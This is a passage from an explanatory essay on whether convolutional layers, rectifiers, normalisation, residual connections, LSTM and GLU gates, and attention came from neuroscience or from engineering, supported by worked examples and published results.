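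Weight sharing means that all the units in a feature map use the same kernel. This greatly reduces the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For example, the first layer of LeCun's 1989 network takes an image of 16 by 16 pixels and has 12 feature maps of 8 by 8 units, or 768 units in total. Each unit has its own bias.

| How each unit connects to the image | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
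|---|---|---|---|
| To all 256 pixels | 196,608 | 768 | 197,376 |
| To its own patch of 5 by 5 pixels | 19,200 | 768 | 19,968 |
| To a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, with one kernel per map | 300 | 768 | 1,068 |

Local connections cut the number of parameters by a factor of about ten, and weight sharing cuts it again by a factor of almost nineteen. Most later networks also share the bias within each map, which would reduce the total to 312. The reduction grows with the size of the image. For a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image and 12 maps of the same size, a locally connected layer would have about 312 million parameters, while a convolutional layer would still have 312.

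### What LeCun changed

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network on 7,291 handwritten digits from mail that had passed through Buffalo, New York. Fukushima's network had learned to group patterns by shape without labels. LeCun and his colleagues used labelled digits and adjusted every layer by backpropagation. Because a shared weight affects the error at many positions, backpropagation adds up the slopes from all of them and uses the total to change the weight. This replaced Fukushima's procedure of choosing the cell that responded most strongly and copying its weight changes to cells at other positions.

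The convolutional network misread 5.0% of 2,007 new digits, while a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 40 units misread 8.1%. The two had similar numbers of parameters (9,760 and 10,690, respectively), so parameter count alone does not explain the difference. But the convolutional network also had more layers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of depth from the effects of local connections and weight sharing.

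LeCun had tested local connections and weight sharing in an earlier experiment, on digits that he drew with a mouse. A fully connected network with one hidden layer got 87.0% of the test images right. A network with two hidden layers and local connections but no sharing got 88.5%. Sharing weights in the first hidden layer raised the score to 94.0%, and sharing them in both raised it to 98.4%. This suggests sharing helped much more than locality did. But there were only 160 test images, so the gain from local connections came to two or three images, and the networks differed in other ways too. The data also favoured weight sharing, because LeCun had made four copies of each drawing at different horizontal positions and divided them at random between training and testing.

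In their Bell Labs papers, LeCun and colleagues justified the design mainly by the nature of the task. They based local connections on "classical work in visual pattern recognition" and cited Fukushima and Michael Mozer on the need to preserve the approximate positions of features. They credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who had used it in 1986 to train a network to tell a T from a C wherever the letter appeared. They noticed that some kernels resembled feature detectors in biological vision, but the resemblance resulted from training.

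The same group's second paper that year, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), added separate pooling layers, which averaged the values in squares of four units. In it, LeCun and his colleagues called the alternation of layers "reminiscent of the Neocognitron architecture" but cited no work in physiology. The patent, *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning neural network for character recognition*, lists benefits including greater tolerance of shifts, fewer free parameters and less need for training data.

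In a 2015 review with Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, LeCun made the stronger claim that convolutional and pooling layers were directly inspired by simple and complex cells. That is true of the neocognitron, which he knew. But the 1989 papers are better evidence of what guided his own network, and they discuss the number of parameters much more than the visual cortex.

### Gershman's objection

Gershman's objection is to weight sharing, which he says contradicted the recordings behind convolutional networks. A convolutional layer assumes that the receptive fields in each map are shifted copies of each other, but the fields that Hubel and Wiesel described in 1959 varied widely. Some had long, narrow centres and others broad ones, and some had unequal flanks or two regions instead of three. Their sizes ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, a large spread when the region of sharpest vision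 covers about 1 degree. The cells also differed in how they responded to movement and which eye could activate them. In a 1974 study, which Fukushima did not cite, Hubel and Wiesel found that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze.

Gershman argues that the unrealistic assumption was also the useful one, because it let engineers share weights and so reduce the number of parameters. His argument fits the opening of the 1962 paper, where Hubel and Wiesel stress the "great diversity" of the cortex's "cell types and interconnexions".

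Variation between cells is compatible with weight sharing, because a convolutional layer has many maps and each can have a kernel of a different shape. It would contradict weight sharing only if the mixture of shapes and sizes changed from place to place. The 1974 study does show such a change, but it also shows that the area of cortex devoted to each degree of the scene shrinks as the receptive fields grow. A piece of cortex of a given size therefore does a similar job everywhere, which is why Hubel and Wiesel titled the study *Uniformity of monkey striate cortex*. Applying a convolution to an image with its centre enlarged and its edges compressed would give roughly this arrangement.

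Even so, similar receptive fields don't show that the cortex shares weights. Two parts of the cortex could develop similar detectors because they receive similar images, without any mechanism for copying synapses between them. A convolutional network uses exactly the same weights at every position, so anything it learns in one part of an image applies immediately to the rest. Gershman is right that Hubel and Wiesel's recordings contain nothing like this.

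Fukushima still took local receptive fields and the hierarchy of simple and complex cells from the cortex. Later research on primates has broadly supported both, finding a series of visual areas in which receptive fields become larger from one area to the next. Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks. His objection rules out only the stronger claim that these networks succeeded because they copied the cortex faithfully.

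Even local connections may have had more than one source. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio trace them to the perceptron of the early 1960s and call this "almost simultaneous" with Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. Rosenblatt designed the perceptron as a model of a nervous system, so this origin is still biological in a sense, but it does not depend on recordings from the visual cortex.

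### Where weight sharing and max pooling came from

Speech recognition provided another route to weight sharing, and the advantage of sharing weights there is clear without any knowledge of the visual cortex. In the late 1980s, Alex Waibel and others built time-delay networks, which apply the same weights to successive stretches of a recording because a consonant sounds much the same whenever it occurs. LeCun and colleagues mention a network of Waibel's with about 18,000 connections but only 1,800 free parameters.

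An early use of max pooling was again in speech, where Kouichi Yamaguchi and colleagues combined it with a time-delay network in 1990 to recognise isolated words. Max pooling does not come from the neocognitron, whose C-cells add up their inputs up to a ceiling, or from LeCun's two 1989 networks. LeCun's first network had no separate pooling layer, and his second used averages.

The speech network used max pooling nine years before HMAX, so HMAX cannot be the origin of the technique, though people in vision often trace it there. HMAX is a model of object recognition in the cortex that Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999. They proposed that complex cells respond to the strongest of their inputs instead of the sum. Suppose one simple cell responds at 0.9 and three others at 0, and in a second image all four respond at 0.25. A complex cell that adds its inputs would respond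 at 0.9 to the first image and 1.0 to the second, so it would respond slightly more to four poor matches than to one good one. A cell that takes the maximum would respond at 0.9 and 0.25. HMAX was a serious attempt to explain the brain, and it may well have encouraged engineers working on vision to try max pooling.

Max pooling resembles lateral inhibition, which some people claim it comes from, but the two have different effects. Strong inhibition between neighbours can leave only the most active neuron firing, and modellers have proposed circuits in which inhibition approximates a maximum. However, lateral inhibition exaggerates the differences between neighbouring neurons and preserves the position of the most active one, while max pooling replaces the whole group with its largest value and discards the position.

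The neocognitron has both lateral inhibition and pooling, as separate mechanisms. Its C-cells pool S-cells within a plane. Fukushima also gave each C-layer inhibitory cells that average the activity of all the planes around a position and suppress the C-cells there, which he called lateral inhibition. The closest thing to a maximum in his design is the selection of the most active S-cell, which is used only during training, to decide which connections to strengthen. In later networks, a better counterpart of lateral inhibition is local response normalisation, which scales down a unit's output when its neighbours are active. The claim linking max pooling to lateral inhibition looks like a later attribution.

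### Judging convolution

The neocognitron's alternating layers are a direct borrowing. Fukushima named the recordings he relied on and included a diagram that matched his layers to types of cell. LeCun got the plan second-hand and combined it with backpropagation and a statistical argument for having few parameters, so his networks count as loosely inspired. Their weight sharing came from engineering. Fukushima's weight sharing is harder to classify, but "loosely inspired" seems fair because he cited the regrowth experiments in 1980, not just when an interviewer asked forty years later.

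Convolutional networks broadly resemble the visual cortex, with small receptive fields in early stages and larger ones in later stages. They resemble it much less in how they acquire their connections, because they use the same weights at every position in an image, and no known process in the brain keeps thousands of synapses exactly equal.

Local connections help convolutional networks because nearby pixels tend to belong to the same object, and weight sharing helps because an edge looks the same in any part of a picture. Both are facts about images and don't depend on how animals see. Waibel's speech network and the T and C experiment suggest that engineers would have arrived at weight sharing without Hubel and Wiesel. It is less clear that they would have alternated feature detection with pooling as early as they did, because LeCun's group had the neocognitron as an example.

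## Where did activation functions, normalisation, skip connections and gates come from?

LeCun's 1989 network had three hidden layers, while some image recognisers of the 2010s had more than a hundred. Very deep networks built on the older design trained badly or not at all. New activation functions, normalisation, skip connections and gates did much to solve this problem, and current language models still use all of them in some form. Biology influenced some activation functions and one early kind of normalisation. The rest came from engineering, although researchers have since found similarities to the brain in much of it.

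### The vanishing gradient

To find the slope for a weight near the input, backpropagation multiplies together one factor for each layer between that weight and the output. Each factor is a connection weight times the slope of the activation function. Until about 2010 most engineers used the sigmoid,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1, or the similar tanh function, which has a range from −1 to 1. Both curves flatten out at the ends. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at its steepest point, x = 0, and only about 0.007 at x = 5.

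In a chain of ten sigmoid units with a weight of 1 between each unit and the next, the activation functions alone shrink the slope to at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth, by the start of the chain. The first weight therefore hardly changes, while the last one learns normally. Engineers call this the vanishing gradient. Larger weights can compensate, but if each layer doubles the slope, ten layers multiply it by 1,024 and training becomes unstable.

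### Rectified linear units

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero:

f(x) = max(0, x)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) has a slope of 1 when its total input is positive, so a chain of ten active units with weights of 1 passes the gradient back unchanged. When the total is negative, the slope is 0 and the unit learns nothing from that example.

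Fukushima used this ramp-shaped function in the S-cells of his neocognitron, decades before it became popular. The web article *ReLU* also credits McCulloch and Pitts with the function, but their all-or-none neurons compute a step function rather than a ramp.

The function returned to machine learning through a mathematical argument. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, worked with networks whose hidden units switch on or off at random, with a probability given by the sigmoid. Such a unit is only on or off, so its output can't show how strongly a feature is present. Nair and Hinton imagined replacing each unit with infinitely many copies that share its weights but are progressively harder to switch on, with biases lowered by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. If the original unit's total input is x, the average number of active copies is very close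 to log(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve called softplus. When x is 2, the average is 2.12 and the formula gives 2.13. Calculating so many sigmoids is slow, so they used max(0, x) with random noise added to x, which gives about 2 for the same input.

Nair and Hinton remarked that a unit made of such copies is "far more interesting" as a model of real neurons, but they gave no physiological evidence. They also described a practical advantage of rectifiers. If the units have no biases or noise, doubling an image's brightness doubles every unit's activity without changing the pattern, which helps when comparing two photographs of a face. They credited Kevin Jarrett and colleagues, who had found in 2009 that rectification improved convolutional networks. On photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, Nair and Hinton's own two-layer network had an error rate of 15.2% with rectifiers and 18.8% with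 on–off units.

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, made the fullest biological case for the rectifier. They cited estimates that only 1% to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at once, whereas sigmoid units with small starting weights all begin at about half their maximum output. They also compared activation functions with the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a standard description of how a neuron's firing rate depends on its input current. In that model, a neuron doesn't fire until its input reaches a threshold, and then its rate rises with the input. A tanh unit responds to strong inhibition with a large negative output, but a firing rate can't be negative. They added that cortical neurons rarely fire at their maximum rate, so a function with no upper limit is a fair approximation.

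Their engineering case was at least as strong. Gradients pass through active rectifiers without shrinking, the function needs no exponentials, and exact zeros produce a sparse code in which a small change to the input leaves most units unchanged. They tested networks with three hidden layers on most of the datasets and two on the photographs of toys. The error rates without any preliminary training on unlabelled data were as follows:

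| Images | Rectifier | tanh | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43% | 1.57% | 1.77% |
| Small colour photographs | 50.86% | 52.62% | 53.20% |
| Distorted characters | 32.64% | 36.46% | 35.48% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds | 16.40% | 19.29% | 17.68% |

Softplus has almost the same shape as the rectifier but never quite reaches zero, so its worse results suggest that an output of exactly zero is useful. A later result in speech recognition suggests otherwise. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, found that rectifiers beat sigmoids. They also tried a "leaky" rectifier, which lets a small fraction of a negative total through. This is less realistic, because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, but according to a course summary of the paper, the leaky version did equally well and learned slightly faster.

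Rectifiers also differ from neurons in other ways. A neuron needs a short rest after each spike, which limits its firing rate, while a rectifier's output has no upper limit. About half of the rectifiers in a new network output zero, whereas Glorot and colleagues cited an estimate that at least 96% of neurons are silent at any one time. They added a penalty to make the networks sparser, and found that accuracy on the digits stayed about the same until about 85% of the outputs were zero. They also multiplied the outputs of half the units by −1 to keep the average near zero. They wrote that these units could be seen as inhibitory neurons or "simply as a way to equalize activations numerically".

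Rectifiers became standard because they made networks train faster. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a convolutional network whose success led much of computer vision to adopt deep learning. They found that a smaller test network reached a training error of 25% six times faster with rectifiers than with tanh units.

The rectifier owes more to biology in some versions than in others. Fukushima used it in a model of the visual system, Glorot and colleagues took loose inspiration from firing rates, and Nair and Hinton derived it algebraically. It helps mainly because its slope does not shrink, which can be explained without reference to neurons. Biological realism can also be a poor guide, as Glorot and colleagues noted at the start of their abstract. The sigmoid is more like a neuron than tanh is, but tanh trains better.

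### Normalisation

AlexNet also contained local response normalisation, in this form:

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

where a is the unit's activity and S is the sum of the squared activities of five units at the same position in the image: the unit itself and its neighbours in two feature maps on either side. If a unit has an activity of 10 and its neighbours are silent, the result is about 5.9. If the four neighbours each have an activity of 100, it falls to about 2.6.

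Krizhevsky and colleagues described local response normalisation as a form of lateral inhibition inspired by real neurons, and reported that it cut AlexNet's ImageNet error rate by 1.4 percentage points. The same laboratory's dropout paper, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, makes the same comparison but concedes that the order of the feature maps is "of course arbitrary". A unit's neighbours in these networks depend only on how the program happened to number the maps, whereas in the brain, which cells inhibit each other depends on where they are and how they connect. This is loose inspiration, because only the general idea of competition came from biology.

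Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, found no benefit from AlexNet's form of normalisation when they trained an 11-layer network with and without it. The error rate was 29.7% with it and 29.6% without it. It also used extra memory and time, so they left it out of their deeper networks. Their result shows that a good image recogniser can do without this kind of lateral inhibition. It does not prove that the gain in AlexNet was an accident, because the two networks differed in depth and kernel size.

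A different kind of normalisation replaced it. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, started from the observation that every layer has to learn from the outputs of earlier layers, which keep changing during training. They called this "internal covariate shift" and tried to reduce it by holding the average and spread of each unit's inputs steady. For each unit, the program takes the totals from a batch of training examples and calculates

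y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training also sets γ and β, which let the network undo the normalisation where that helps. If a unit's totals for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance are both 5, and the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Ioffe and Szegedy's image network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy without batch normalisation, and 13.3 million with it. A higher learning rate and several other changes cut this to 2.1 million. One of those changes was removing local response normalisation, which was no longer needed. A version of the network with sigmoid activations reached 69.8% with batch normalisation, but without it never did better than guessing among the 1,000 categories.

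Because each result depends on the other examples in the batch, the method works poorly with very small batches and is awkward for sentences of varying length. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) avoided both problems by taking the mean and variance over all the units in a layer for a single example. The arithmetic is otherwise the same, so if four units have totals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for one image, they get the same four normalised values as before. If a brighter image doubles all the totals, the normalised values do not change. In a test of matching captions to pictures, the right caption ranked first in 48.5% of cases with layer normalisation, compared with 46.6% without it.

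*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains that layer normalisation suits networks that process text because it does not rely on batch statistics, which can be unreliable when sequences differ in length. Many current language models use a simplified version called RMSNorm, which divides by the typical size of the activities without subtracting the mean.

These methods resemble divisive normalisation, a neuroscience model that divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of other neurons. The model helps explain cross-orientation suppression, where a cell in the visual cortex responds less to a bar at its preferred angle when a second bar crosses it. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) calls AlexNet's normalisation "loosely related" to this effect. Layer normalisation also has something in common with divisive normalisation,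 since both divide by activity that the same image produced.

Ioffe and Szegedy knew of divisive normalisation, at least as a method for processing images, because they cited a 2008 paper on it by Siwei Lyu and Eero Simoncelli. They decided against using statistics from a single example because this discards the absolute scale of the activations. Ba and colleagues later did use such statistics, but they arrived at the method by modifying batch normalisation, and their stated reasons concerned batch size and sentence length. This is not clearly a case of convergence, since Hinton, one of Ba's co-authors, had earlier put lateral inhibition into AlexNet. An engineering origin still best fits the reasons given in both papers.

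The likeness may also have little to do with why layer normalisation works. Xu, Sun and colleagues found in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) that keeping the activities steady mattered less than the effect on the slopes used in training. The mean and variance depend on the units' totals, so backpropagation also passes through them, which re-centres and rescales the slopes. The theory of divisive normalisation in the cortex describes how neurons respond to an image and has no equivalent of this backward step.

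### Skip connections

By 2015, normalisation and careful starting weights allowed researchers to train networks with dozens of layers, but extra layers could still make the results worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained "plain" networks on ImageNet and got an error rate of 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause.

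This was puzzling because a deeper network can always match a shallower one, at least in principle. It could copy the shallower network's layers and have the extra ones pass their input along unchanged. Gradient descent was failing to find even that solution. He and colleagues made it easy to find by adding each block's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

A residual block outputs F(x) + x, where F(x) is what its layers (usually two or three) compute from the input x, and the "+ x" is the skip connection. The layers therefore learn a correction to the input, called the residual, instead of the whole output. If no correction is needed, training only has to push the layers' weights to zero, and the block passes x through unchanged.

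| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The two kinds of network had the same number of parameters, so the skip connections alone account for the gain of 3.5 percentage points at 34 layers. Residual networks with up to 152 layers did even better, and a group of them won the 2015 ImageNet competition. However, on a smaller set of photographs, a network with 1,202 layers fitted the training images almost perfectly but misclassified 7.93% of new ones, compared with 6.43% for a network with 110 layers.

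*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) found the same pattern in simplified networks. Going from 32 layers to 44 made the measure of training error 3.54 times worse in plain networks and 1.51 times worse in residual ones, so skip connections reduced the problem there without removing it.

People often say that skip connections help by preventing vanishing gradients, as *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) does. If F has a slope of 0.1 in each of ten blocks, the slopes multiply to one ten-billionth without skip connections. With them, each factor becomes 1.1 and the product is about 2.6. But He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be what made their plain networks hard to train, because batch normalisation had kept the gradients at a healthy size. They suspected that deep plain networks learn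 extremely slowly, although tripling the training time did not help. Their measurements are better evidence about these networks than the general argument is, but skip connections may well preserve gradients in networks without normalisation.

Kaiming He and colleagues traced residual networks to other engineering work. They cited multigrid methods, which solve differential equations by calculating corrections between coarse and fine grids, and image-search methods that store the difference between a feature and the nearest entry in a dictionary. They also cited earlier networks with shortcuts. None of these precedents comes from the study of the brain, so the label is engineering origin.

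The cortical reading followed four months later. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, asked how a network with hundreds of layers could resemble a visual pathway with about half a dozen areas. They pointed out that if every block of a residual network has the same weights, the whole stack is equivalent to a single block applied repeatedly:

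new activity = F(old activity) + old activity

This describes a recurrent network, one whose units feed their activity back into themselves. The visual cortex has many feedback connections, so a few areas, each running for several cycles, could perform the computations of a much deeper network.

Liao and Poggio tested the idea on small colour photographs. Networks that reused the same weights at each step had far fewer parameters but kept most of their accuracy. One recurrent network with two connected stages and shared weights beat their residual networks that didn't share weights.

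These experiments show that much of a residual network's depth can be repetition, but they don't show that the cortex repeats itself in the same way. Liao and Poggio needed different normalisation statistics for each time step to get good results, and a brain circuit would have to keep count of the steps to do the same. They also estimated that each step would take 20 to 50 milliseconds in the brain, so the ten steps in their main comparison would take 200 to 500 milliseconds. Yet they cited evidence that useful information reaches the last visual area within about 100 milliseconds. A slower and more accurate stage of recognition could still work this way. Liao and Poggio were explaining a successful design after the fact, and skip connections, which current language models use throughout, became standard without their explanation.

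### Gates and long memories

The vanishing gradient problem is worst in recurrent networks that read long sequences. These networks update their state at each word or sound, and backpropagation works back through every update. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, a hundred steps reduce it to about 0.00003 of its original size, and the network cannot learn that an early word affects a late one. A factor of 1.1 would instead enlarge it almost 14,000 times.

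Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber addressed this in 1997 with the long short-term memory, or LSTM. They wanted a path along which the error would neither shrink nor grow, which requires a factor of exactly 1 at each step. So they built a memory cell that keeps its value by default, and added gates to control what enters and leaves it. In the later standard form,

new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

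output = o × tanh(new memory)

The gates f, i and o are sigmoid units that take the current input and the previous output. Each gives a number between 0 and 1, where 0 blocks the signal and 1 lets all of it through. With f = 1 and i = 0, a memory of 0.8 stays at 0.8 until the gates change. With f = 0.99, 37% of the slope along this path remains after a hundred steps. The 1997 version had no f and always multiplied the memory by 1. Felix Gers and others added f, the "forget gate", a few years later so that the cell could clear its memory.

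Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the LSTM could learn connections across more than 1,000 steps, far more than earlier recurrent networks could. It became a standard tool for speech recognition and translation until transformers displaced it after 2017. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had solved an equation for a stable gradient, so the LSTM counts as an engineering design, even though its name comes from psychology.

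Neuroscientists have since looked for gates in the cortex. But according to an essay in The Transmitter, LSTMs and similar networks often lack biological realism, partly because digital computers can easily perform operations, such as gating, that are hard for neurons. Gating is hard for neurons because it requires multiplying one signal by another.

Costa, Shillingford and Assael (2017) had already proposed a way round this in *Cortical microcircuits as gated-recurrent neural networks*. In their network, inhibitory cells control the flow of information by subtraction. To reduce a signal of 0.8 to 0.2, an ordinary gate multiplies it by 0.25, while an inhibitory cell subtracts 0.6. They matched the network's parts to known types of excitatory and inhibitory connections in the cortex. The network performed about as well as an LSTM at classifying images presented as sequences and at predicting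 text.

Costa and colleagues wrote that gated networks had inspired their model, so here neuroscientists borrowed the idea from engineering. Their result makes gating in the cortex more plausible by showing that a circuit with more realistic parts could do a similar job. But they had to change the LSTM's central operation to fit the cortex, and because their version only matched the LSTM's performance, the result gives engineers no reason to prefer it.

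### Gated activation functions

Gates outlived the LSTM by moving into the activation function. Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit in 2016 for convolutional networks that predict text. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the early success of gating to the LSTM and says that Dauphin and colleagues used it to help gradients pass through the network. The unit calculates two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies one by the sigmoid of the other:

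output = σ(w·x + b) × (v·x + c)

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the sigmoid in gated units with other functions. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates attention layers with ordinary two-layer networks, and Shazeer put the gated units in the two-layer networks. The SwiGLU variant uses the Swish function, x × σ(x), and the GEGLU variant uses the GELU function, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random number falls below x. Both functions look like a rectifier with a rounded corner that dips slightly below zero.

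A gated layer needs three sets of weights instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. He then trained each network to fill in missing stretches of text. The scores below are log-perplexities, which measure how poorly a network predicts the missing words, so lower is better.

| Activation | Score after full training |
|---|---|
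| ReLU | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.683 |
| Gated, with sigmoid | 1.663 |
| Gated, with no activation function | 1.648 |
| Gated, with ReLU | 1.645 |
| Gated, with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gated, with GELU (GEGLU) | 1.633 |

Replacing ReLU with GEGLU lowers the perplexity itself by about 4%. Shazeer trained each full-length network only once, but shorter runs varied by no more than about 0.01, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) independently confirmed the benefit. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.865 with the standard transformer to 1.807 with GEGLU and 1.806 with SwiGLU.

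In Shazeer's results, every gated layer outperformed every ungated one. This was true even of a gated layer that simply multiplies two weighted sums. That layer has no threshold or silent state, the features that Glorot and colleagues had compared with neurons. The shape of the activation function made some difference, but the multiplication seems to matter more.

SwiGLU is also less like a firing rate than the rectifier it replaced, because its output can be negative. If the gate's weighted sum is −2 and the other weighted sum is 1.5, the output is about −0.36. Shazeer mentioned no biology, so comparing the multiplication to the way dendrites can act as AND gates would be a later attribution. He offered no other explanation either, attributing the success of these designs to "divine benevolence".

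*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still describes the success of GLU variants as poorly understood, and studies how gating affects optimisation to find an explanation. Engineers adopted them anyway, and by 2024 SwiGLU was the most widely used variant in new language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) lists SwiGLU in Alibaba's Qwen3 and GEGLU in Google's Gemma.

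## Where did attention and the transformer come from?

Attention lets a neural network combine its inputs differently for each result it calculates. The transformer uses it in every layer. The name comes from psychology, but the researchers who introduced attention were trying to fix a fault in translation software, and the human example that one of them remembers came from his school English lessons.

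### The bottleneck in early neural translation

In 2014, neural translation programs typically consisted of two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read the source sentence word by word, and its final state had to represent the whole sentence. The decoder then produced the translation from that state, also word by word. The state was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translations became much worse as sentences grew longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this fixed size was the cause.

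Their program keeps a separate list of numbers for every source word. One recurrent network reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards, and their two states at a word form its "annotation", which describes the word in its surroundings. Before each word of the translation, the program makes three calculations:

score: eⱼ = a(s, hⱼ)

weight: αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σ exp(eₖ)

context: c = Σ αⱼhⱼ

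Here, s is the decoder's current state and hⱼ is the annotation of source word j. The scoring function, a, is a small network trained together with the rest of the model. The second formula, called the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third takes the weighted average of the annotations, which the decoder uses to choose its next word.

Suppose the program is translating "the blue house" as "la maison bleue" and each annotation has two numbers instead of the real program's 2,000.

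| Source word | Annotation | Score for "maison" | Weight | Score for "bleue" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.04 |
| blue | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.84 |
| house | (4, 1) | 3 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.11 |

The context for "maison" is (3.49, 0.93), close to the annotation of "house", and the context for "bleue" is (0.50, 1.80), close to the annotation of "blue". The small weight on "house" in the last column also helps, because the French adjective needs a feminine ending to match "maison". Bahdanau and colleagues give a similar example, in which "the" becomes "l'" only because the next word is "man", which is "homme" in French.

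The softmax weights change smoothly with the scores, so the scoring network can learn from errors in the translation. If the program used only the word with the highest score, a tiny change in the scores would either make no difference or abruptly switch the choice to another word, which would leave backpropagation with no useful slope.

Bahdanau and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. After training on English–French sentences of up to 50 words, the older design scored 17.82 and the new one 26.75. The new design scored 21.50 even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words. In one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the older design turned "his status as a health care worker" into "his state of health", while the new one translated the phrase correctly.

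Attention may not account for all of the gain, because only the new program's encoder read the sentence in both directions. The results for long sentences are better evidence of its effect. The older program's scores fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the new one's held up even at 50 words or more, as one would expect if the fixed-size state had been the bottleneck.

### A school exercise and a late name

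Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, asked Bahdanau how the idea arose and published his emailed answer in December 2024. According to Turing Post, which quotes the email and summarises the rest of the story, Bahdanau was an intern in Bengio's laboratory and first planned to move two "cursors" through the source and the translation. He took this plan from a speech recognition model by Alex Graves, but it was too complicated to finish during the internship. A simpler version, in which the cursor moved through the source at a fixed pace, worked but seemed inelegant.

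Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor. He wrote that the idea was "sort of inspired by translation exercises" he did while learning English in middle school, in which his gaze moved back and forth between the two texts. He called the program RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last rounds of editing.

The paper mostly supports this account. It calls the method a "soft" search and the program RNNsearch. The word "attention" appears in only one passage, on the fourth page. Bahdanau remembered it being added to the conclusion, but a small mistake like that is to be expected after ten years. The paper names Graves's work on generating handwriting as the closest precedent and cites no psychology or brain research. It doesn't mention the school exercises either, but few technical papers would include such a memory.

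Bengio told Turing Post that he knew of earlier work on neural networks that attend to parts of an image, including a 2010 paper by Hugo Larochelle and Hinton. He too compared the method to human translators, who concentrate on a few words at a time. He likened the older design to reading a whole book in French and then writing the English version from memory. His account fits Bahdanau's, though he gave it after the email had become public.

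Bengio noted only that cognitive science and neuroscience had earlier work on attention, and Bahdanau said that cognitive science papers had not influenced the idea. Turing Post goes further than either of them by concluding that these fields inspired the mechanism. "Loose inspiration" is still a fair label, because Bahdanau can name the thought that led to the idea and what he changed as a result. But that thought came from his own experience of translating, and there is no record that any scientific finding about eyes or brains played a part. The psychological name is a later attribution, since Bengio added it when the method already worked.

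Bahdanau also believes that someone else would have found the idea once graphics processors (GPUs) were fast enough. An earlier invention supports him. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-inventor of the LSTM, described "fast weight programmers", in which one network continually rewrites the weights of another. Researchers showed in 2021 that these are equivalent to a form of attention without the softmax. There is no evidence that Schmidhuber's work influenced Bahdanau, so engineers seem to have arrived at similar mathematics independently.

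### Why the transformer dropped recurrence

Bahdanau's program still used recurrent networks both to read the source sentence and to write the translation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed them and called the result the transformer. According to a footnote, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, in which the network processes each word of a text using the other words. The footnote also credits Noam Shazeer, who later tested the gated activation functions, with the transformer's form of attention.

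In self-attention, the program multiplies each word's list of numbers by three learned sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents what is relevant to the word, the key is what other words' queries are compared with, and the value is the content passed on. The full calculation is

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ stands for the match between every query and every key, which the program finds by multiplying their entries in pairs and adding up the results.

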